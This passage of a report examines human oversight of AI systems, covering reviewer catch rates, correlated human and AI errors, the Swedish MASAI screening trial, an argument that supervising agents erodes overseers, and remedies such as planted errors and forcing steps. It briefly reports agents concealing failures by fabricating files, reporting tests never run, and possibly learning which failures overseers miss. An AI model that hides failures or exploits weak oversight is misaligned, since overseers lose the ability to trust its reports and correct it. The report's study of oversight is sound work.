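Here V is the number of minutes spent checking, and κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find a fault when there is one. In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a fault that escapes takes up 600 minutes of someone's time. A checker who weighs these times correctly lets through about 0.85 faults per 100 drafts, whatever the AI's error rate, as long as that rate is above 0.85%. Below that, checking takes more time than it saves.

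With these costs, the checker should catch about 92% of faults when 10% of drafts are faulty, and about 79% when 4% are. Checking time falls from about 12 minutes per draft to 8, and the checker misses about as many faults as before. A better AI therefore saves time without making the work safer, and the lower catch rate isn't a sign of complacency.

The outcome is worse if the checker trusts the AI too much. If 4% of drafts are faulty but the checker believes only 0.4% are, they would check nothing and miss all four faults per 100 drafts. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, so the result is not direct evidence about people. When told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true error rate.

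### Rare errors with large costs

A count of escaped faults gives a misspelt label the same weight as a deleted database, so the count can fall while the harm rises. Suppose the old system let through 40 faults per 1,000 changes, of which one cost $50,000 and the rest cost $100 each, for a total of $53,900. If the new system lets through only 28, but two of them cost $50,000 each, the total nearly doubles to $102,600.

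The team might not notice. If expensive faults averaged two per 1,000 changes, about one in seven batches of 1,000 would contain none. To show with 95% confidence that such faults occur in no more than one change in 1,000, the team would have to audit about 3,000 changes and find none.

Lijo suggests that anyone claiming that AI saves time should also report how much time a missed error would have to take up to cancel the saving. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if those errors take less than 600 minutes each to fix, on average. A team administering drugs probably could not accept that trade, though a team drafting slides easily could.

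### When people and machines miss the same cases

As with Skitka's two-person crews, a second check adds little if both checkers miss the same cases. If a radiologist and a program each miss 20% of cancers, both will miss 4% if their misses are unrelated, but 20% if they always miss the same ones.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this overlap on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. They collected judgements from 416 paid raters and used the most common of three answers. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, while that between the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60. For the radiologist and the program, a correlation of 0.41 would mean both miss about 11% of cancers, and 0.60 would mean about 14%. A person can therefore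 be a more useful second check than another model, even if the two are equally accurate.

That advantage shrank when the raters had help from AI. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with one kind of help and 64.5% with another. But on the questions that the model got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from about 36% to about 21%. In one set of detailed examples, they also recognised only 81% or 85% of the unsafe plans, depending on the kind of help, compared with 90% without it. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would not have seen that the overseers were correcting fewer of the model's mistakes.

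Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design these comparisons to establish cause. The raters were also not professionals, and the researchers chose questions that both people and models found hard.

In breast screening, the overlap is large but incomplete. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, the figure stayed at about 45%, so the upgrade mostly helped with cancers that people were already finding. But if about a tenth of examinations get the top score, 45% is far above chance, and the program could have drawn attention to some cancers that radiologists missed.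 Other interval cancers were probably not visible at the time of screening.

A smaller study of women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips, *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, found less benefit, with the AI locating only three of the 18 cancers that screening had missed. However, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, found that the cancers AI missed were typically smaller than those people missed (a median of 9 mm against 21 mm), which suggests that AI and people have different weaknesses. But the researchers selected 26 cancers on which AI and at least one reader had disagreed, so the result can't show how often both miss the same cancer.

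Two people can also make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites John Knight and Nancy Leveson's finding that programming teams working separately made correlated errors. It argues that organisations have to measure whether a reviewer's errors are independent of a machine's, and that a badly organised review can easily destroy that independence. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals audit clinicians' and AI systems' errors on the same cases, though it has not yet tested this in a working clinic.

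### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that a combined system can improve while people do less checking comes from the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening supported by AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. Radiologists could see the score from the start, which the researchers hoped would make them more alert to cancer in high-risk examinations and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones. The software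 also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn the marks on only after reading the images without them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the later results. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

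| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers are the trial's closest measure of missed cancers, although some grew only after the screening. Their rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher), so the trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. It did not establish a reduction, although ecancer reports one.

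The higher share of cancers found at screening is also hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the other 65 would presumably have appeared later or not at all. The share found at screening rises either way, though early detection may save lives if the cancer would have appeared later and leads to unnecessary treatment if it never would have. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. But Sánchez notes that the trial was not designed to measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

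The trial cannot show whether the radiologists became less vigilant. They might have read each image less carefully and still found more cancers overall, because the software helped and the riskiest examinations got two readers. They did not simply defer to the software, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women whose examinations it put in the highest-risk group (about 1% of examinations), although they were told to recall all of these women except when the finding was an obvious false alarm. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the research team is now running the software on the other group's images to study how AI affected the radiologists' own reading.

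The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for. If working with AI made them worse at reading without it, the trial would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that colonoscopy trials have this problem. All but two of the radiologists had more than five years' screening experience. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), warns that the results may not apply to less experienced readers, other software or other countries.

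Non-randomized studies elsewhere had similar results. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while radiologists' workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without it.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

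Mitchell and colleagues argue the opposite in their August 2026 paper. They claim that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires, and that developers could then train agents in ways that make the problem worse. The evidence for the steps in this argument varies greatly.

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make errors that people miss when they review the result | Programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment | Measured on short coding tasks |
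| Overseers approve actions without checking them properly | Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a planted dangerous command | Measured, but the testers had little at stake |
| Long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs | One disputed colonoscopy study found a loss, and two others did not | Unsettled |
| Developers train agents on careless approvals | Developers commonly train models on human feedback | Conjecture for approvals of agents' actions |
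| The training favours agents whose work is easy to approve | Users prefer chatbots that flatter them | Conjecture for agents |
| Agents learn which failures overseers tend to miss | Some agents have concealed failures, for example by fabricating files | Concealment measured, learning from lax oversight conjectured |

One study cited as evidence of lost skill found that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. This is at most weak evidence that experienced overseers find fewer errors.

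The training loop is the most original part of the argument, but Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". A tired overseer might approve a weak plan because its explanation sounds fluent, when an alert one might have rejected it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training could make the next agent more fluent and its plans easier to skim, and the next overseer would then find it even easier to approve them without thinking.

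Training on an overseer's approvals would favour fluent plans only if those approvals depended on style. An overseer who approves everything gives the developer no information about which plans are better, so the danger comes from one who still rejects some plans, but for poor reasons. The developer would also have to rely on the approvals without checking whether the approved work was any good. Nobody has yet shown all of these conditions occurring together.

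Even if every step of the argument were true, the combined system could still let through fewer errors than people working alone if the agents improved enough. The argument is strongest for rare and damaging failures, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect overseers to adapt to agents the way users learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often as part of a plan that keeps changing. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

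The difference is real and will make adapting harder, but people may still manage it. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that people adapt when they find out what they missed, but they seldom find out in ordinary work. No study has tracked overseers' catch rates long enough to establish whether they adapt.

Others think better explanations and records of what an agent did will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can themselves be wrong or encourage trust, and that no screen design can make up for an overly long shift or an overseer who lacks the necessary expertise.

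Good tools can help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed cases that courts decide without hearing from the defendant. Those with an AI assistant were more accurate and 24% to 34% faster, and they rejected more of the invalid cases. But software that checks AI work also has weaknesses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models that look for missing information in AI-written clinical notes. Five kinds of remedy, including reworded prompts and repeated votes, failed to make them reliable enough to use. Physicians also missed most planted errors in the simulations that Raj Ratwani described, so handing the task back to people would not solve the problem. MASAI supports the reply in another way, because its benefit came from rules about who reads what and when, as well as from the software.

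The most far-reaching objection is that developers will make agents follow human intentions so well that the agents need little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that safety rules require oversight now, and that training on users' preferences can reward the fluent style that makes people scrutinize agents less.

The objection is right in principle, since a low enough error rate makes routine checking a waste of time. But someone has to establish that the rate is low enough. In Lijo's example, auditors would have to find no errors in 352 drafts to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, and the audit's reliability depends on the people doing it. Pointing out that rules require oversight is a weaker reply, because a rule can require something that doesn't work. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers increasingly train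 models on feedback from other AI systems. They present this as a loss of human correction, but it also means that careless human approvals have less influence on training.

### More work than people can review

As in code review, overseers can fall behind without becoming less vigilant. If agents produce more work than a team's reviewers can properly check, the team has to slow the agents down, find more reviewers, or check less.

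In the opening example, tripling the number of changes without adding review time leaves a third as much time for each change. Under Lijo's search formula, this alone would lower the catch rate from 60% to about 26%. About nine of the 12 faults would escape, slightly more than the 8.4 in the table, even though the reviewers were as careful as ever. To bring the number of escaped faults back down to four, they would need about 3.6 times their original review time.

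Reviewing a random third of the changes at the old pace would catch slightly fewer faults, about 2.4 instead of 3.2. But if the reviewers can tell where faults are likely to be, and the third they choose contains 80% of them, they would catch nearly six.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. One likely reason is that the second system made it easier to tell which answers were doubtful.

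Many companies still limit the problem by keeping agents' runs short. The same paper cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Longer runs would save more labour but leave people more to check at once.

Hiring reviewers also helps less when many agents work with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the risks. A company that runs all the agents can at least stop them. But when one company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, each company controls only its own agent, and an error may arise from the exchange between them. Reviewers at either company could check everything their own agent did and still lack the information or authority to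 correct the error.

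## Training, work design and rules that keep overseers alert

Mitchell and colleagues are pessimistic about oversight but do not want companies to give up on it. They list more than 20 remedies, including enforced breaks and rewards for careful review, and urge developers and employers to combine several. They drew these remedies from research on automation and psychology and did not test them on people who supervise AI agents.

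Most of the remedies protect attention, and a few protect skill, motivation or shared standards. They differ in how much effort they require from a tired overseer. A prompt such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" helps only if the overseer thinks about it, while a compulsory break helps even if the overseer hasn't noticed that they need one.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

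Warning people that a system can fail seems to do much less than letting them watch it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on the simulated life-support system from the Berlin group's other experiments. They told all the students that the computer aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had caught.

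In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid failed to report two faults and misdiagnosed a third. At the first unreported fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to react before a reading became critical, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in practice. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only heard the warning had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in practice. Training of this kind lets people first experience a failure where it does no harm.

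Having seen missed alarms did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had seen missed alarms looked at the readings more often while all seemed well (19 clicks a minute against 14), but they checked diagnoses no more thoroughly. In 2006 the same laboratory had found that trainees who saw wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses better but did not watch more closely between alarms.

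Bahner and colleagues regard this precision as desirable, because people should distrust only the functions that fail. But it makes training harder, because no trainer can demonstrate every way a coding agent might fail. The life-support aid could fail in two main ways, while a coding agent can misread the assignment, delete the wrong file or report a test it never ran. The groups were also tiny (18% was two people), and the test came on the same day as the training. The alertness that programmers showed after a visible failure may have faded within a task or two.

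### Planted errors at airport checkpoints

Planted errors can keep exposing overseers to failures after training ends. Airports have the longest experience with them, because many countries require threat image projection at security checkpoints. The software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener then learns whether they caught it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

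The practice addresses people's tendency to miss rare things more often than common ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by asking students to find a letter T among similar shapes. In the first of four experiments, a T appeared on only 10% of 250 screens. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained a T, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, with no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planted screens raised detection from 68% to about 76%.

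Planted targets worked even when students got no feedback on them. Becker and colleagues conclude that the planted targets help mainly by making people expect targets more often. Making people wait before they answered did not solve the problem, nor did showing them which parts of the screen they had not yet looked at.

The benefit of planted targets was as narrow as the benefit of failures in training. When students searched for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the more common planted target. A team that plants only missing-refund errors in an agent's code may therefore train its reviewers to look for missing refunds.

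Letters on a screen are very different from luggage, but some evidence comes from real checkpoints. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. Governments classify the performance data, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gain is.

### Drills for reliance on AI

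*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes drills in which an organisation secretly makes an AI system's advice worse and records whether the user notices. In the paper's main example, a language model drafts doctors' emails to patients and is instructed to insert a small medical mistake in about one email in a thousand. The software blocks these emails and warns any doctor who tries to send one. Doctors who fail repeatedly are sent on a course.

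The organisation has to choose a mistake that matters but isn't obvious, and make sure it can stop the drill in time. Doctors could suspend drills during an emergency. In nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. They also expect side effects. Staff may become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or switch to chatbots that nobody monitors.

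At that rate, a doctor who sends 50 emails a day would see about 12 planted mistakes a year. If the doctor caught eight of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. A department of 50 doctors would see about 600, enough to measure the department's catch rate well. But one planted mistake in a thousand emails would hardly change how often a doctor expects to find one, so drills this rare are better suited to measuring vigilance than to raising it. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, the planted screens raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%.

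A person can miss an AI's error without having relied on the AI too much. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem one would have solved better alone. A doctor who would have made the same mistake unaided needs medical training, and a lecture on vigilance would not help. They outline a trial of drills with about 150 medical students but report no results. They argue for the drills largely by analogy with the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff.

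### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A forcing step makes people think before they can accept an AI's output. They may have to record their own answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or click to request it. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a Harvard experiment in which such steps worked better than explanations when researchers made a simulated AI give wrong suggestions.

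Participants had to pick the ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. When the AI was wrong, they picked correctly 8% of the time if its suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and 27% of the time with a forcing step, such as recording their own answer first or waiting 30 seconds. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing steps recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The steps did not reduce the AI's overall benefit. Recording an answer first did not work significantly better than waiting.

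Recording people's first answers also lets an employer see how often they switch after seeing the AI's answer and whether they switch in the right cases. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that when a person's final answer matches the AI's, an observer cannot tell from that answer alone whether the person relied on the AI or already agreed with it. But people can become attached to their first answer. The breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed formed their own opinion first and then barely considered the AI's.

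Participants in the Harvard experiment disliked the forcing steps, and those who gained most were already inclined to reason things through. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on biased AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing step failed to reduce the advice's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing steps may therefore be least helpful to the people who most need them. *Communications of the ACM* quotes a prediction that professionals in medicine and law will accept the extra effort more readily than consumers, who usually abandon such systems.

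Agents often present a plan before they act, which seems a natural time for a forcing step. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

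People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and people who considered changed steps accepted the most, which was the only significant difference. Neither question was clearly better than no question, although according to the paper's summary the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". In an adjusted analysis in the same paper, people with that question even had lower odds of an accurate verdict than people with none (odds ratio 0.45). This contradicts the simple averages and may be a coding error. Participants found the question about changed steps more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would have picked the worse one.

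Another approach is to hide the AI's answer and ask the person to settle only part of the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares this with showing people the model's two best answers, using 122 low-confidence questions. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Settling part of the problem did not produce this imbalance, but it takes more preparation because someone has to divide the problem sensibly.

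### Fewer decisions and shorter shifts

Employers can also help overseers stay alert by asking for their attention less often. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking, and grouping related actions so that the overseer reviews them together. This could reduce approval fatigue, but Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts alone would not be enough.

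Software can take over much of the routine checking by running tests, looking for exposed passwords and blocking forbidden commands, which leaves people to review plans and consequences. Suppose 100 changes contain ten faults. A reviewer who catches 60% of them without automatic checks lets four through. If automatic checks stop eight of the ten, only two get through even if the reviewer misses both.

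The reviewer may well miss both of the remaining faults. Faults are now rarer, and no test covers the two that remain, such as a program that runs correctly but doesn't do what the customer wanted. To recognise such a fault, a reviewer has to understand what the customer wanted and how the system works, which reviewers used to learn partly from routine checking. Reviewers in this position need evidence they can examine quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. For a refund program, a list of customers' balances before and after would probably help more than a fluent account of the plan.

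Breaks and rotation address tiredness and monotony. Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shared shifts for long-running tasks, and moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same job. Nobody seems to have tested these measures on people who supervise AI agents, but older research supports the idea of rotation. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy reported that people who took over monitoring by hand for ten minutes in a flight simulation caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. When overseers rotate mid-task, the new one has to work out what the agent has done so far. The operators Bainbridge described came in early for the same reason.

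### Regular practice without AI

Practising the task without AI protects overseers' ability to judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do this regularly, partly so that the organisation always has someone who understands the task. Casner and colleagues' advice that pilots practise their mental skills more often probably applies to these overseers too.

It is unclear how much practice would be enough. If AI caused the Polish doctors' detection rate to fall, the colonoscopies they still did without AI did not prevent the decline. Deliberate practice with feedback might work better, because a doctor who misses a growth during a normal examination usually never finds out.

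Practicing without AI takes time, and on live cases it can harm someone. If AI helps radiologists find more cancers, a patient whose scan is read without it for practice loses that help. Hospitals can avoid this by using old scans with known outcomes, or by letting radiologists commit to a reading before they turn the AI on. A software team can have developers write some low-risk changes by hand, though this is slower.

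### Separating the person who benefits from the person who approves

An overseer who gains from an approval has a motive not to look too closely. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore have someone else give the approval, and would drop targets that reward output volume. They draw on earlier work that says good oversight requires an overseer who wants to do it well, gains from doing it well, and is competent to do it.

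An approver from another team has less to gain from merging an agent's change, but may also know less about it. The developer who commissioned the change benefits when the team merges it, but usually knows best what it was meant to do. The company could ask the developer to write down what the change should do before the agent starts, and have the approver test the result against that description. This takes two people's time, and both may still trust the same misleading test results.

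Changing what reviewers are held accountable for may be cheaper. Students made fewer errors when they expected to explain their decisions, though imposed accountability did not help professional pilots. Reviewers who get credit only for the number of changes they approve have little reason to slow down. Rewarding careful review directly is harder, because a reviewer who finds no errors may have been careless or may have had none to find. The employer can plant errors as one way to tell the difference.

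### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act turns some of this advice into a legal standard. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires suppliers to provide systems in a form that lets overseers stay aware of it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

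For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces, Article 14 also forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because a second person added little in Skitka's cockpit experiment, where both students relied on the same aid.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later date to AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. A coding agent does not count as high-risk merely because it writes software, so much of the work where agents are most common will remain outside Article 14.

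A supplier might satisfy Article 14's requirement on awareness of automation bias with instructions that barely change what people do. Most of the students whom Bahner and colleagues had only warned still missed the aid's first silent failure, and Skitka's lessons on automation bias reduced only commission errors. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, though Hunter and colleagues argue that it gives companies a legal reason to test for over-reliance.

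### When checking the overseers becomes surveillance

Any such test collects data about employees. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, whether people disagree with the agent less over time, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance.

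They also warn of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A developer judged by review time can leave a change open without reading it, and one judged by how often they disagree with the AI can reject a few harmless commands each day. Planted errors are harder to game because the reviewer has to find them, but someone who rejects everything would catch them all, so the employer has to count false alarms too.

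Planted errors can also mislead if they look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional airport screeners to rate 600 images from one European airport, where software had added threats to the images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. This figure was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had added it to a bag. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the planted threats, but some may have noticed that an image looked fake without recognising the weapon. If screeners start searching for fakes, the test could make them worse at finding real guns. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, because about two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

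Staff will probably accept monitoring more readily if it cannot easily hurt them. An employer could show each person their own results and give managers only the team's, which are also more reliable because any one person sees few planted errors. But managers would then not know who needed help. Airport screeners have no such protection, and it would be hard to justify when a missed bomb could kill everyone on an aircraft. Most office mistakes are less serious, so the protection is easier to justify there, and monitoring that makes people hide their mistakes could do the organisation more harm than good.

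### Ranking the remedies by evidence

| Remedy | Mainly protects | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planted errors during work | Attention | Four laboratory experiments and a favourable comparison between airports |
| 2. Seeing failures in training | Attention | Small experiments from one laboratory, on a task close to checking AI advice |
| 3. Forcing steps | Attention | Several experiments with mixed results |
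| 4. Having to explain decisions | Motivation | Helped students but not professional pilots |
| 5. Teaching people about automation bias | Standards | One experiment with fewer commission errors and no change in omissions |
| 6. Fewer decisions, breaks and rotation | Attention | Indirect evidence from older studies of monitoring |
| 7. Unaided practice | Skill | Evidence that unused skills fade, but no test of practice among AI overseers |
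| 8. Separate approval | Motivation and standards | Accident reports and argument |

Planted errors and training rank first and second, with little between them. Planted errors were tested in larger experiments and have some support from a real workplace, while the training experiments used a task more like an AI overseer's. Both remedies work mainly against kinds of error that people have already seen, so an employer has to keep adding new kinds.

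The measures near the bottom of the ranking are there mostly because they haven't been tested. Breaks and separate approval are unlikely to do harm, so employers can reasonably adopt them without waiting for a trial. Practicing without AI on live patients could lead to a missed diagnosis, so hospitals should test it on old cases first.
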